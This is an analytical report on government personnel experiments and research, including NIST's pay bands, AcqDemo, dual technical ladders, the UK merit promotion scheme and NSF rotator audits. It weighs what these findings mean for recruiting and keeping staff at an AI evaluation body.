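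NIST could also pay recruitment and retention allowances. By mid-1991 it had paid 18 recruitment allowances, averaging $6,283, and only two retention allowances, averaging $7,500. Cassady explains that managers seldom needed retention allowances because they could give top performers cash awards of up to $10,000. Two cases are too few to show whether retention allowances keep people from leaving.

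NIST put new scientists and engineers on probation for three years instead of the usual one, although a supervisor could end the probation at any time after the first year. It wanted supervisors to see a full cycle of research before they made a hire permanent. The same reasoning applies to test designers, who may work for a year before the model their test was meant for appears. But longer probation would also make a small new body's experts easy to dismiss for three years.

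The project did not close the pay gap between NIST and industry. The Hay Group, a pay consultancy, compared pay and benefits each year and found that NIST's scientists and engineers received 9.4 per cent less than their industry counterparts in 1988 and 5.8 per cent less in 1990. The law let the director raise pay towards the market level, but only by the same percentage for every employee. This prevented larger rises in occupations where NIST was short of people, and the budget did not allow a general rise. GAO's *Federal Personnel* (1992) confirmed that NIST had not used the power, which lapsed that year.

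The trial provides only limited evidence about AI evaluators. NIST's pay bands helped managers compete when companies paid 5 to 10 per cent more on average. CAISI already uses the same system of bands, but the gap between its advertised salaries and Anthropic's is several times wider.

### What the NIST evaluation found

Before the project began, a contractor telephoned staff to ask about the old personnel system. In 1989 a second contractor, University Research Corporation, sent a questionnaire that repeated many of the questions. Supervisors' answers changed the most.

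| Supervisors who agreed that | 1987 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| they had enough authority over their employees' pay | 18% | 38% |
| they had enough authority to influence how NIST classified jobs | 36% | 53% |
| paperwork for filling vacancies took too long | 70% | 39% |
| negotiations over job classification had delayed hiring | 52% | 18% |
| they had enough authority to promote people | 45% | 49% |
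| top management generally supported their personnel decisions | 64% | 60% |

Other staff were less enthusiastic. Of those who answered, 47 per cent favoured the project, 18 per cent did not and 32 per cent were undecided. While 33 per cent agreed that bands matched pay to competence better than grades had, 27 per cent disagreed. But the share who felt the classification system limited their careers fell from 61 to 21 per cent, the largest change in attitude that Cassady reports.

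In May 1991 GAO told Congress that the evaluation of the first two years "was not sound". It thought the contractor, University Research Corporation, had proposed a fairly strong design but carried it out poorly. The contractor had used other parts of the Commerce Department as comparison sites without showing convincingly that they resembled NIST. GAO also objected to comparing the two surveys, because 96 per cent of staff had answered the telephone survey and only 57 per cent had returned the questionnaire. OPM acknowledged and corrected some of the weaknesses but stood by the contractor's reports. GAO examined only the methods and offered no view on whether the project worked.

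The low response to the 1989 questionnaire matters less for some results than for others. Even if everyone who ignored it felt that the classification system limited their career, the true figure would have been 55 per cent instead of 21. The true figure for 1987 was at least 59 per cent, so the share certainly fell, unless people answer differently on paper than on the telephone. Support for the project is much less certain. If 47 per cent of the 57 per cent who responded were in favour, only 27 per cent of all staff had definitely endorsed it.

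GAO's objection to the comparison sites is harder to answer, because any claim about retention depends on them. Cassady's evidence on retention comes from managers. In October 1987, before the project, NIST collected examples of hiring and retention problems. One division had lost ten scientists in three years to private employers who paid $11,143 more on average. In March 1991 NIST asked managers to write down cases in which the new rules had helped, and five of the replies were about people a division had kept. Because NIST collected failures before the change and successes after it, the examples would have suggested an improvement whether or not retention had improved. The 1991 cases do show how the rules could work. For example, the division that ran NIST's research reactor kept its operators by matching salaries at other reactors more closely.

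OPM's later review is more favourable. It reports that NIST kept more of its high performers than the comparison sites did, and that its staff had become less likely to leave over pay. The project did not raise NIST's pay costs in the first two years, but after eight years NIST's average salaries were about 10 per cent higher than comparable General Schedule salaries because its managers had decided to compete harder with industry. The gain in retention may therefore be due as much to higher pay as to the pay bands and appraisals that managers used to distribute it.

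The ordinary rules also changed during the trial, when the Federal Employees Pay Comparability Act of 1990 reformed pay for most of the civil service. In 1992, GAO found that many of NIST's powers were available to other agencies, and that the main exceptions were pay bands and performance pay. This helped the evaluators in one respect, because a later difference between NIST and its comparison sites is more likely to come from those two features than from allowances that everyone could use.

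### The Commerce Department's repeat, 1998

Congress made NIST's system permanent in 1996. In 1998 the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, tried the same system on 2,645 people elsewhere, including staff who compile economic statistics, study fisheries and forecast the weather. Commerce wanted to know whether rules that had suited a physics and engineering laboratory would also work for other occupations. An AI evaluation body has to ask the same question about its own staff before it copies a metrology institute such as NIST.

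Booz-Allen & Hamilton, a consultancy, evaluated the project. Its first report, in June 2000, drew on 42 interviews with staff under the new rules, 32 focus groups with staff at the comparison sites and a survey of more than 1,400 people across both groups. Supervisors in the project considered their pay system more flexible than supervisors outside it considered theirs, and managers believed higher starting salaries had already helped them recruit good candidates. People with higher ratings received larger rises and bonuses.

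That last result shows that managers followed the rules, but it doesn't show that the money made better-rated people stay longer. Establishing that takes several years of data on departures. The evaluators also made early effects harder to measure by using this report as the baseline for later years, although it described staff already working under the new system. Any improvement in the first months would have been counted as part of the baseline.

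The Commerce Department's salary records also had problems. For its 2004 report, GAO checked the reliability of salary data from six demonstration projects and published the figures for all except Commerce. Without sound salary figures, evaluators could not judge how much the department had paid for any gain in retention.

The first report also found that staff both inside and outside the project wanted more discussion of their work and thought their supervisors were too busy to provide it. This applies to any body that wants to pay by performance. At an AI evaluation body, a supervisor would have to read a designer's transcripts closely to score the work fairly, but that supervisor is often running the next test.

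### The defence acquisition workforce

AcqDemo, a demonstration project for the Defense Department staff who buy weapons and equipment and manage the contracts, began in 1999 with about 5,000 people. It was the first such project to cover an occupation instead of an organisation. Managers score each person's contribution to the mission and compare the score with that person's salary. Someone whose contribution exceeds their pay can expect a larger rise than a colleague who contributes as much but already earns more.

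This workforce is spread across many sites, so the research organisation RAND compared individuals rather than laboratories. Lewis, Werber and colleagues (2017), in *2016 Assessment of the Civilian Acquisition Workforce Personnel Demonstration Project*, used statistical controls to compare staff in AcqDemo with similar staff under the General Schedule. Salaries, salary growth and retention were about the same in both groups. AcqDemo staff started on higher pay but received fewer promotions, partly because each pay band contains several grades, which leaves fewer promotions available.

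This is the most careful of the retention estimates, and it shows no overall gain. The system paid people roughly what they would have earned anyway, so there was little reason to expect it to keep more of them. At NIST, by contrast, managers raised average pay well above the General Schedule, and OPM reported better retention of high performers. These are only two cases, studied with different methods. At most, they suggest that the amount of money matters more than the structure of the pay bands.

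Even if overall retention is similar, AcqDemo could still keep more strong performers and fewer weak ones than the General Schedule. Lewis and colleagues found that AcqDemo staff with higher contribution scores had higher salaries, faster pay growth, more promotions and a greater likelihood of staying. But this compares only people within AcqDemo. Good performers may also stay longer under the General Schedule, because they win promotions and enjoy the work, in which case the pay system would not be the cause. Better evidence would be a larger retention gap between strong and weak performers inside AcqDemo than outside it, but the General Schedule has no contribution scores with which to measure that gap.

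Fewer than half of the staff surveyed saw a link between contribution and pay, and a majority doubted the fairness and transparency of some part of the system. Lewis and colleagues suggest several reasons, including the difficulty of measuring performance objectively, particularly for managers, and pay caps that narrowed the differences between salaries.

The project is still running. RAND has published another assessment, for fiscal year 2025. In a June notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, the department invited comments on changes to the project.

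### Which findings survive

The four projects probably produced better results than they would have at randomly chosen laboratories, because the sites that tried new rules had managers who wanted them or, in NIST's case, a congressional committee behind them. OPM concluded that such a reform needs a senior champion and a supportive culture, and that a new system will not fix an unhealthy organisation. A ministry that imposes the same rules on a reluctant evaluation body should expect weaker results.

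The trials also changed many rules at once, and OPM admits that nobody can separate the effect of one rule from that of the whole package. NIST introduced pay bands, performance pay, flexible starting salaries, faster hiring and longer probation on the same day. Longer probation alone could have improved its staff, because supervisors had three years to dismiss weak scientists. For the same reason, these projects don't show what a dual ladder achieves by itself, although NIST had one throughout.

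A subtler problem affects every finding about high performers, because the managers who want to keep people also score them. Suppose a unit has 100 people, 50 of them better than the rest, and five from each half will leave next year, so quality has nothing to do with leaving. Managers hear that four of the five better leavers have other jobs lined up, and give them low scores to avoid wasting rises on them. They give high scores to four weaker people who will stay. One of the 50 people with high scores then leaves (2 per cent), compared with nine of the 50 with low scores (18 per cent), and an evaluator wrongly concludes that the system is keeping the best people.

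Managers can also bias the figures the other way, by giving a high score to someone with an outside offer who then leaves despite the pay rise. Comparison sites cannot fully correct for either bias, because a score under ordinary rules affects pay much less, so managers have less reason to adjust it. At NIST, a change in the rating scale for the 1991 appraisals altered what counted as a high performer midway through the trial. Scores from outsiders would help. For example, experts from another institute could read a sample of each evaluator's test designs without knowing who wrote them.

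The evidence is strongest on hiring. NIST's supervisors reported much less delay, managers at NIST and elsewhere in Commerce credited flexible starting pay with winning candidates, and RAND found higher starting salaries in AcqDemo after controlling for other differences. These findings also make sense, because a manager who can offer more money sooner will lose fewer candidates. The evidence on costs is fairly sound too. Average pay rose by 2 to 3 per cent at the Navy's laboratories and by much more at NIST, where managers chose to spend more, so pay bands neither force costs up nor hold them down.

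The claim that performance pay keeps the better staff is plausible but much less well supported. OPM reported it for the Navy's laboratories and for NIST, and the pattern within AcqDemo is consistent with it. All three results depend on managers' scores, and evaluators compared the trial with other sites only in the first two. None of the four projects offers good evidence that new rules reduce total turnover.

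An AI evaluation body would find the performance pay harder to copy than the hiring rules. NIST placed its pay pools at division level so that each would have enough people to rank but few enough for the manager to know everyone's work. In a body of 40, the manager of a pool of eight test designers would know their work, but one generous rise would use up most of the pool's money. If the other designers resented the rise and left, the body would lose more of them than the rise had kept.

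## Surveys and follow-up studies of technical ladders

The NIST trial could not isolate the effect of its technical ladder. Companies have used such ladders for longer and in greater numbers, and most of the research on them comes from industrial laboratories. *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1990) dates the first ladders to more than forty years before its publication.

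### How a technical ladder works

All staff share the lower grades, and the ladder splits into technical and managerial branches at the level where the next promotion would ordinarily mean running a team. Above the split, each technical grade has an equivalent managerial grade. In the company that Katz and colleagues studied, both branches began just above the project supervisor.

Managers usually have to wait for a vacancy to be promoted, but specialists can be promoted without one because their grade is attached to them rather than to a post. The candidate writes up their best work, and a panel of senior specialists, sometimes from other organisations, compares it with written criteria that require broader influence at each rung. A test designer might reach one rung by building reliable tests, the next by changing how colleagues build theirs, and the top by influencing evaluation bodies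 in other countries.

SHRM, an American association of human resources managers, advises employers to set the pay range for each post from market data, and to give equal rises and benefits for promotion on the technical or management track. It also recommends wider pay ranges at levels where people stay longer, which suits specialists because they may spend a decade at one level. For AI specialists, however, equal treatment conflicts with market rates, because a machine learning engineer costs more to hire than a civil servant who manages ten people. A body that pays both equally will underpay the engineer or overpay the manager.

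Authority is the hardest part of the management ladder to copy to the technical one. Managers who move up routinely get more staff and a larger budget, while specialists get only what the employer has written into the grade. At an AI evaluation body, that could be a computing budget, time free from assigned projects, a say in which tests to build, or the right to hold back a report until its flaws are fixed. Without any of these, a promoted specialist gets only higher pay and a new title.

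### What engineers say they want

Allen and Katz's *The dual ladder* (1986) reports a survey of nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists in nine American organisations. Respondents rated three options from 1 to 7: promotion up the technical ladder, promotion up the managerial ladder, and the chance to work on the "challenging and exciting" projects that interested them most, regardless of promotion. Projects came first for 45.8 per cent of respondents, management for 32.6 per cent and the technical ladder for 21.6 per cent. runtimelog's *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), a blog post about software careers, quotes the survey question.

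Accounts of the sample differ. The blog post gives 2,157 respondents, including managers, while teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cover ten organisations and give shares of 48, 32 and 20 per cent. The shares rank in the same order in both sources.

The survey's wording favoured projects, which weakens the blog post's suggestion that technical ladders are a waste of effort. It described projects as "challenging and exciting" but promotion only as "a higher-level position", and respondents gave up nothing by choosing projects. In practice, an engineer who stays with interesting projects usually gives up the pay and standing that come with promotion. A technical ladder is meant to remove that sacrifice, so a good one may help many of the people who put projects first.

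Older respondents were much more likely to choose projects. Either people lose interest in promotion as they age, or the older generation had always cared less about it. Allen and Katz (1991) put the question again to 84 of the original respondents nine years later, in *The treble ladder revisited*. Their answers had shifted towards projects, which supports the ageing explanation. But they were only about 6 per cent of the first sample, and people whom researchers can still find after nine years may be unusually settled. Promotion, or the lack of it, also changed what people said they wanted, though not always in the expected direction. Some of the older engineers may have stopped wanting a promotion they no longer expected to get.

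Most later surveys found that projects were the most popular choice. McKinnon found that 58 per cent preferred projects in an American survey of 1987, and Hesketh and colleagues found that 45 per cent did in Australia in 1992. But in Garden's 1990 survey of software developers in British high-technology companies, 46 per cent preferred management and 20 per cent preferred projects. Garden suggested that national culture or company size might explain the difference. Of all these samples, Garden's developers had jobs most like those of AI evaluators, so a body that assumes all its engineers want to avoid management may be wrong about nearly half of them.

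### Who climbed, in one company

Katz and colleagues, unusually, tracked what people did. They began with 345 technical staff on 61 projects at one large company laboratory. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, everyone listed the people they had talked to about work. Five years later, the researchers checked who had been promoted on each ladder and who had left.

Almost 37 per cent had left, or about 9 per cent a year, although the company was growing strongly. The researchers analysed only the people who had stayed and were in the age groups that received most of the promotions, so the study cannot show whether a technical promotion, or the hope of one, kept anyone at the company.

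It does show that promotion depended on the supervisor. Some supervisors were "gatekeepers", who ranked in the top fifth for contact both with their own department and with professionals outside the company. Among staff who had worked for a gatekeeper, 7 of 17 rose into management, compared with 7 of 46 who had worked for someone else. The pattern reversed on the technical ladder, where 1 of 28 rose under a gatekeeper and 17 of 121 under other supervisors. When the supervisor had taken the technical ladder, 10 of 24 subordinates did the same.

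Katz and colleagues attribute the match between supervisors' and subordinates' ladders to influence, since young engineers learn from the boss what success looks like. Another possible explanation is that the company used its technical ladder mainly for research staff, so supervisors and subordinates rose on the same ladder because they did the same kind of work. Among people whose supervisor was promoted on the technical ladder, two-thirds of those in applied research rose on that ladder, compared with one in eight in product development. The journal version, *The Influence of Supervisory Promotion and Network Location on Subordinate Careers* (Katz, Tushman and Allen, 1995), keeps the main result and adds that a supervisor's position as a gatekeeper mattered more than which ladder the supervisor took.

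Senior managers also rated how much the 18 technically promoted people were now contributing. Ratings were higher for those who had had more contact with marketing, manufacturing and other parts of the company five years earlier (a correlation of 0.66), but were unrelated to age or type of work. With only 18 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.3 and 0.9, and the raters may have favoured people they had heard of. Still, this is the only finding here about how to keep a senior specialist useful. An evaluation body could easily act on it by sending test designers to talk to the policy officials who read their reports.

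An earlier study by Katz and Tushman found that gatekeeping supervisors helped to keep young technical staff for the long run. In this company, all but one of the gatekeepers went into management. If a technical ladder never attracts the best-connected people, they move away from technical work, and the laboratory may lose some of their juniors as well.

### How ladders go wrong

The oldest complaint about technical ladders is that companies use them for people who have missed a management promotion, because this is kinder than dismissing them. Other staff notice, and come to see a technical promotion as a sign that someone was not good enough to manage. Allen and Katz thought this happened gradually, as companies that started with strict criteria began to reward loyalty instead of technical work.

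Companies responded by having reviewers from inside and outside the firm check promotions. The oil company BP's exploration arm redesigned both tracks with staff at all levels to avoid the "dumping ground", according to *Designing a Dual Career-Track System*, an article from ATD, an American association for workplace trainers. These measures are sensible, but nobody seems to have compared ladders with and without them. Katz and colleagues, who list many such reforms, concluded that researchers still knew very little about how technical staff made sense of the system.

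A ladder can also be nearly empty at the top, as at NIST, where senior executives far outnumbered Fellows. In a body of 40 people, the top technical rung might hold one person or nobody, and young evaluators who see nobody there have little reason to believe they could reach it.

The complaint about influence is more serious because equal pay does not resolve it. Managers gain staff and budgets as they rise, while specialists gain freedom to choose their own work but often lose any say in what the organisation does. ATD's *Repairing a Dual-Ladder CD Program* describes a company whose engineers had this problem. Managers made the decisions, and technical roles were only loosely defined. One large company gave people on the top technical rung the title of vice president, which helps with prestige but does not give them more power.

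Earlier work by Katz and Tushman suggests that specialists on the technical ladder are isolated at least partly because companies promote isolated people onto it. Supervisors who talked more to colleagues inside the organisation tended to rise into management, while the more isolated ones tended to rise on the technical side. If isolation comes before promotion, including specialists in planning meetings afterwards may be too late. The promotion panel would do better to ask whether other teams use a candidate's work before promoting them.

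Some engineers want neither the technical nor the managerial ladder. *Project Work as an Antidote to Career Plateauing* (1985) examined a shrinking engineering organisation that also had a track for project managers. Technical specialists who had stopped advancing grew less satisfied with their jobs, as earlier research had predicted, and the article recommends project work as a remedy. An evaluation body can offer that more easily than most employers, because each new model brings a new project.

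### Promotion on individual merit in Britain

The British government has promoted scientists without giving them management duties since at least 1968. In June of that year a minister, Harold Lever, told Parliament that "special merit" promotion already let scientists and engineers concentrate on research (Hansard, 1968). The same month, a committee under Lord Fulton took nearly the opposite view of what specialists needed in its report on the civil service, finding that many lacked the authority they deserved and should have more chances to manage and make policy (quoted in Government Office for Science, *The future of the Civil Service*, 2013).

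By January 1975 the merit scheme accounted for about a fifth of all promotions at senior scientific levels, according to another minister (Hansard, 1975). On that month's salary scales, promotion from Principal to Senior Principal Scientific Officer raised maximum pay by 40 per cent, from £5,550 to £7,750. Scientists promoted on merit got the same rise as those promoted to run a division.

UKRI, the government's main research funder, now runs the scheme for its own science facilities and four other bodies, among them the Natural History Museum and the British Antarctic Survey. It had 55 holders in June 2026. UKRI's *Research Councils' Individual Merit Promotion Procedure* (2025) sets out how a candidate gets through:

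1. The scientist submits a nomination. A director must support it and confirm that personal research will take up most of the scientist's time for the next five years.
2. A panel rejects weak cases on paper. For the rest it asks at least three specialists outside the employer for an opinion, or four for the two higher levels. One or two of them must belong to research groups abroad.
3. Two or three panel members and at least one outside expert interview the candidate about past work and future plans.
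4. The full panel decides in May. Nobody can appeal.
5. The panel reviews each holder within five years and can withdraw the grade.

These rules address several of the complaints about company ladders. Outsiders judge the science, so a director cannot use the grade to console a failed manager. Katz and colleagues had complained that companies discuss past work when deciding technical promotions and promise when deciding managerial ones, whereas UKRI asks scientists for a five-year research plan. Directors must report any holder if research stops being the major part of their job over two consecutive years, which guards against drift towards administration. The scheme protects scientists' research time but does less for their influence, because it gives them no part in running the institute.

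UKRI describes the scheme as a way to retain leading scientists in a competitive market but gives no departure rates to support this. It could test the claim by comparing how long narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected candidates stay. The scheme has 55 holders, so UKRI would need many years of panel decisions to learn much.

An AI evaluation body could copy most of the procedure. The criteria already cover people who apply existing knowledge, including software developers, and accept technical reports and design documents as evidence. The panel would also suit a small body because it brings in one or two outside specialists in each candidate's field, according to UKRI's *Research Councils' Individual Merit Promotion Scheme* (2022). These specialists can judge promotions more impartially than, say, eight test designers could judge one another's.

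Two of the rules would cause trouble. First, candidates must have a high degree of recognition outside their own organisation, but an evaluator whose best work is in a confidential report to an AI company may have none. Referees with security clearance could read the report, but few of them know the subject and are independent of both government and the companies. Second, nominations close on 31 October and the decision comes in May, which gives rival employers seven months to make an offer.

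The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, has its own specialist ranks. *Our science fellows* equates a Science Fellow with a professor and describes the appointment as a chance to keep concentrating on one's own field. *Our principal fellows* lists about a dozen people in the rank above, not all of them meteorologists. Paul Selwood is a software engineer who makes weather models run faster on supercomputers, and Richard Lawrence designs large computing systems. Their appointments are the nearest British precedent for giving high rank to the sort of engineer an AI evaluation body employs. Some Principal Fellows also have leadership roles. Kirstine Dale, the Principal Fellow for data science, is also chief AI officer and leads a programme on AI forecasting.

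Specialists elsewhere in government have a weaker career ladder. The UK government's *Government Science and Engineering profession strategy 2026* classes 35 per cent of science and engineering roles as "deep specialist", meaning that they require expertise in one narrow area most of the time. An evaluation of the previous strategy found gaps in support for these specialists. The government promises them a development programme in 2026 and is working on a reward framework to ease skills shortages and make pay more consistent. Its plans for the most senior levels still focus mostly on turning scientists into leaders, and include a pilot scheme by 2027 to prepare them for the Senior Civil Service.

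### What government scientists say about staying

In 2012 the Government Office for Science surveyed 2,172 civil servants with a science or engineering background and put many of the same questions to 2,165 scientists and engineers working elsewhere.

| Share of respondents who | Civil service | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| felt positive about their career prospects | 26.4% | 47.1% |
| felt their wider skills were underused or undervalued | 40.9% | 15.6% |
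| would prefer to stay in their current role for the next five years | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| felt very or often influential in their role | 60% | 53.5% |
| worked flexibly in some form | 80.8% | 65.8% |

The civil servants had more flexible hours and felt slightly more influential than people outside the civil service, but their prospects for progression discouraged them. Half named a lack of suitable roles in their field as the biggest barrier to their ambitions. Of the respondents, 56.5 per cent wanted to deepen their specialist knowledge and 34.3 per cent wanted more management responsibility; they could choose both.

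Interviews with 18 senior civil servants who had scientific backgrounds help explain the pessimism. Some had heard advice to drop the title "Dr" when applying for policy jobs. One said that when seeking promotion, "I'd minimize my science background". Others had met no such prejudice or thought it was fading. According to the review, departments also tended to judge performance against general civil service skills rather than professional depth, so a specialist could do excellent technical work and get little credit for it in an appraisal.

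The comparison is imperfect because people chose whether to answer, a trade union helped to circulate both questionnaires, and 55 per cent of the outside group were engineers, who may have had a better job market. The civil service was also shrinking in 2012, so posts were scarce for everyone. These faults could explain a small difference, but hardly a gap of 20 or 25 points.

Employees' intentions to stay or leave are a poor guide to whether they do. Among the civil servants, 20.5 per cent hoped to move to an employer outside the civil service within five years. If only these people had left, and all of them had, the exit rate would have been about 4.5 per cent a year, half the rate at the company that Katz and colleagues followed. Some would not have found a better job, and others who expected to stay would have left after a call from a recruiter. The survey also missed everyone who had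 already resigned, whose reasons would have been the most useful.

AI evaluators get more of those telephone calls than fisheries scientists did in 2012, and their salary gap is far wider, so a ladder that would have satisfied the 2012 respondents might not keep evaluators. More recent evidence on government scientists is thin. The profession's last member survey, in 2023, had a response rate of 7 per cent. The government is aiming for 25 per cent in the next survey, due by the end of 2026.

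## Audits of fixed terms, rotating staff and special pay

Auditors can see records that employers rarely show to researchers, such as payroll files, staff loan agreements and declarations of financial interest. In the US government, GAO and the agencies' own inspectors general do most of this work. They check whether an agency followed the rules, how often it used a power and what it spent. They seldom ask whether the people it hired did good research, because no regulation defines good research and judging it takes specialists.

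The most heavily audited temporary experts in government are the rotators at the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at American universities. Most rotators are academics on loan, and they help decide which projects get money.

### How the loans work

NSF borrows most of its rotators under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which would also let a university lend a researcher to CAISI. A loan can last two years and may be extended to four. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains that the person must have held a career post with the lender for at least 90 days before the loan. Agencies at first used the law mostly to send their own people to state and local governments. Since 1975 they have used it mainly to bring in university staff, according to GAO's *The Intergovernmental Personnel Act Mobility Program*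 (1989).

Federal staff who go out on loan must afterwards work for the government for as long as the loan lasted. An AI evaluation body could therefore lend a test designer to a university for a year and be owed another year of government service. Agencies rarely do this. In the seven organisations for which GAO gathered figures, 519 people arrived on loan between fiscal years 2016 and 2020, and 41 went out. Officials said they could not do without an employee for years while the post stood empty.

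The agencies were more willing to borrow staff, who arrived faster than new employees, cost less for short-term needs, and could work on a large federal project without giving up tenure. But borrowed staff made up less than 1 per cent of the civilian workforce at each agency. The government-wide total is unknown because OPM's records are incomplete. GAO asked OPM to fix them, but OPM disagreed.

### What a rotator costs

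About 12 per cent of NSF's staff were on loan. The agency's Office of Inspector General compared 184 of them with permanent staff in similar jobs, and its *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) put the extra cost of using staff on loan at $6.7 million a year.

| Extra yearly cost per rotator, 2012 | |
|---|---|
| Salary | $16,420 |
| Living allowance or moving costs | $7,819 |
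| Trips to continue their own research | $5,856 |
| Pension, health and other benefits | $4,278 |
| Compensation for lost consulting work | $1,836 |
| State tax refunds | $239 |
| Total | $36,448 |

The total is only approximate. The salary line is too high because it includes the excess for every rotator who earned more than the average permanent employee in an equivalent post but subtracts nothing for those who earned less. The living-cost line is too low because it compares an allowance that rotators receive every year with a moving payment that permanent recruits receive once. Spread over a ten-year career, the average moving payment of $12,853 comes to about $1,300 a year, which would raise the rotators' excess from $7,819 to about $19,400.

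Working time is left out. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) let its staff spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research, and 93 per cent of the rotators took part. A rotator who used all 50 days worked for NSF for about four-fifths of a normal year.

From fiscal year 2017, NSF reduced what it paid for new rotators. It required universities to pay at least 10 per cent of salary and benefits, stopped paying for lost consulting work and limited paid trips home to 12 a year. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) reported that 54 of the first 55 home institutions covered by the cost-sharing rule paid, and NSF gave the other a waiver. *Rotator Study* (Freyman, 2022), NSF's own evaluation of the programme, counted 185 rotators in 2016, 174 in 2017 and 201 in 2020. An AI evaluation body could probably ask universities to share the cost too, although these counts don't show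 whether some of the best candidates began turning down the posts.

Freyman also calculated that by 2019 a rotator cost less than a comparable permanent employee, counting only salary and benefits. By GAO's figures, NSF spent another $4.2 million on rotators' living allowances and research trips in 2017, or about $26,000 per rotator. Including these costs would probably eliminate the saving.

### Vacancies and lost knowledge

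In 2009 a Senate committee complained that rotation left gaps in NSF's management. NSF's inspector general investigated, and the office's *Audit of NSF's Workforce Management* (2010) found that 15 of 75 senior science posts were vacant, counting those with only an acting head. Outside reviewers had earlier said that a time-lapse picture of NSF's executives would look like "many blinking lights".

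Rotation does not appear to be the main cause of the vacancies. Rotators and other temporary staff held most of the directors' posts, while nearly all the deputies were permanent. Yet 7 of 42 directors' posts were vacant (17 per cent), compared with 8 of 33 deputies' posts (24 per cent). According to GAO, by November 2017 rotators held a larger share of executive posts than before (29 of 88), and only four posts were vacant. GAO's count covers slightly different offices from the earlier one, and GAO may have treated acting heads differently. Even so, vacancies should have risen with rotation if it were the main cause.

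The evidence that agencies lose knowledge through rotation is more direct, though it comes from a few interviews. One rotating division director told NSF OIG that they had not known the job included mid-year staff reviews. A permanent programme director told GAO that a rotating executive who had no experienced deputy was inefficient for the whole first year. If that is typical, learning the job takes up half of a two-year loan and a quarter of a four-year stay.

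NSF's usual remedy is to pair a rotator with a permanent colleague. In 2017, rotators led six of the seven research directorates, and each had a permanent deputy. The rotators the auditors interviewed valued the help, but NSF never required pairing, and in two divisions rotators held both the top post and the deputy post.

Rotators can also block the promotion of permanent staff. One employee told GAO that whenever a rotator left an executive post, another rotator filled it. NSF officials agreed that this was common. They also said that 32 of the 88 executives had once held ordinary staff posts at NSF, so promotion was limited but possible. Always filling senior posts with rotators may discourage specialists as much as leaving those posts vacant.

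### Who may manage federal staff

For years NSF let rotators supervise permanent employees and appraise others' work without requiring written appraisals of the rotators themselves. NSF's personnel office proposed such appraisals in 2005, but the agency had not adopted them when the inspector general reported five years later, after which it agreed to do so.

In July 2022 OPM clarified that someone on loan from a non-federal employer may lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, but may not rate, reward or discipline federal staff. NSF OIG's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that NSF had not changed its practice by October 2024. Rotators then held 27 of its 279 supervisory posts, including half of the division directorships. They directly supervised 197 of NSF's 2,002 staff and indirectly supervised another 827.

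NSF's *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), a memo to staff, announced that rotators would leave senior executive posts within 30 days and that NSF would cut its temporary workforce from 368 to a target of 70. A body that relies on borrowed experts can lose most of them through one decision, without a layoff procedure. Permanent staff left as well, and NSF lost 18.3 per cent of its workforce between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations*. An NSF official has since called the remaining 1,300 or so too few.

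AIP reports that directorate heads now run NSF's directorates, while assistant directors provide scientific leadership. An AI evaluation body could divide the work this way from the start, with a career official handling appraisals and a borrowed scientist deciding which tests to build. Without such a division, the OPM rule means that the more scientists a body borrows, the more of its few permanent experts it must turn into managers.

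### Conflicts of interest

By law, most ethics rules for federal employees also apply to people on loan. They may not take part in any matter that would directly affect their own finances or those of their home employer. After they leave, they may not try to influence the government on someone else's behalf in a case they worked on. Energy Department officials told GAO that some candidates had turned down loan assignments because of such restrictions.

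NSF faces a particular risk of conflicts of interest because its rotators come from universities that seek its funding. It stops them from leading their own grants before they arrive and bars them from decisions about proposals from their home university. They may not apply for new grants while they work at NSF. For a year after they leave, someone else must negotiate with NSF on their behalf.

NSF OIG's *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest* (2015) described weaknesses in the handling of one rotator's case. NSF OIG's *NSF Controls to Mitigate IPA Conflicts of Interest* (2017) then tested how well the conflict-of-interest controls worked. The auditors asked three rotators to open computer files on grants they had once led. A warning appeared each time, but all three rotators could click past it, though with visible discomfort. One of them now headed the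 division that had funded her project and could read the confidential reviews of that project.

The auditors also found three rotators who had applied for new grants in 2014 while still at NSF. NSF funded two of the applications, one of them for $783,506 on the day the applicant's loan to NSF ended. NSF's lawyers argued that two of the three were continuing earlier work, which the rules allow. NSF also declined to lock the files because it thought rotators were very unlikely to look at their own. The audit showed weak controls but no improper influence on decisions, which a test of three people could hardly have detected.

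These rules would disrupt an AI evaluation body more than NSF. NSF has hundreds of programme directors, so a colleague can usually take over a proposal from a rotator's university. CAISI has a small staff and tests models from a few companies. If a university has a large research contract with one of those companies, a scientist on loan from that university may have to stay out of every test of the company's models, and perhaps out of comparisons with its rivals. A body should therefore ask about company funding before it signs a loan agreement.

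Security checks also matter because evaluators handle unreleased models. NSF OIG's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process*, published in 2023, made five recommendations about how NSF screens rotators. The public listing shows two still open, including one to ensure that problems found during screening reach someone who can resolve them.

### The question auditors kept asking

In its 2001 report *National Science Foundation*, GAO asked NSF to record the results each time it lent out staff. In 2013 NSF's Office of Inspector General found that nobody at the agency was responsible for measuring what rotators contributed. In 2018 GAO found that NSF had still not fully evaluated the rotator programme. Officials replied that rotators' separate effect was hard to see because they worked alongside permanent staff on the same tasks.

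NSF responded with Freyman's study, which reports that the number of states with no rotator fell from 11 to 6 between 2016 and 2020, and that the share of rotators from outside research-intensive institutions rose from 15.7 to 20.4 per cent. Both changes are aims of the programme, but they don't show whether rotators choose better projects than permanent staff do.

NSF could have learned more by comparing the later results of projects recommended by rotators and by permanent programme directors, after allowing for differences between fields. The comparison is easier because both groups do the same job, often within one programme. An AI evaluation body could learn sooner by asking an outside expert to repeat a sample of tests without knowing who designed them.

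### Why short terms suit DARPA

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, treats turnover as part of its design. Its programme managers usually stay three to five years, and most are not on loan. DARPA borrowed only 33 people under the 1970 law in the five years GAO examined, and its officials said the agency's own salary limits were one of the main obstacles to borrowing more. One of the borrowed managers ran artificial intelligence research programmes that, according to DARPA, led to major advances in voice recognition.

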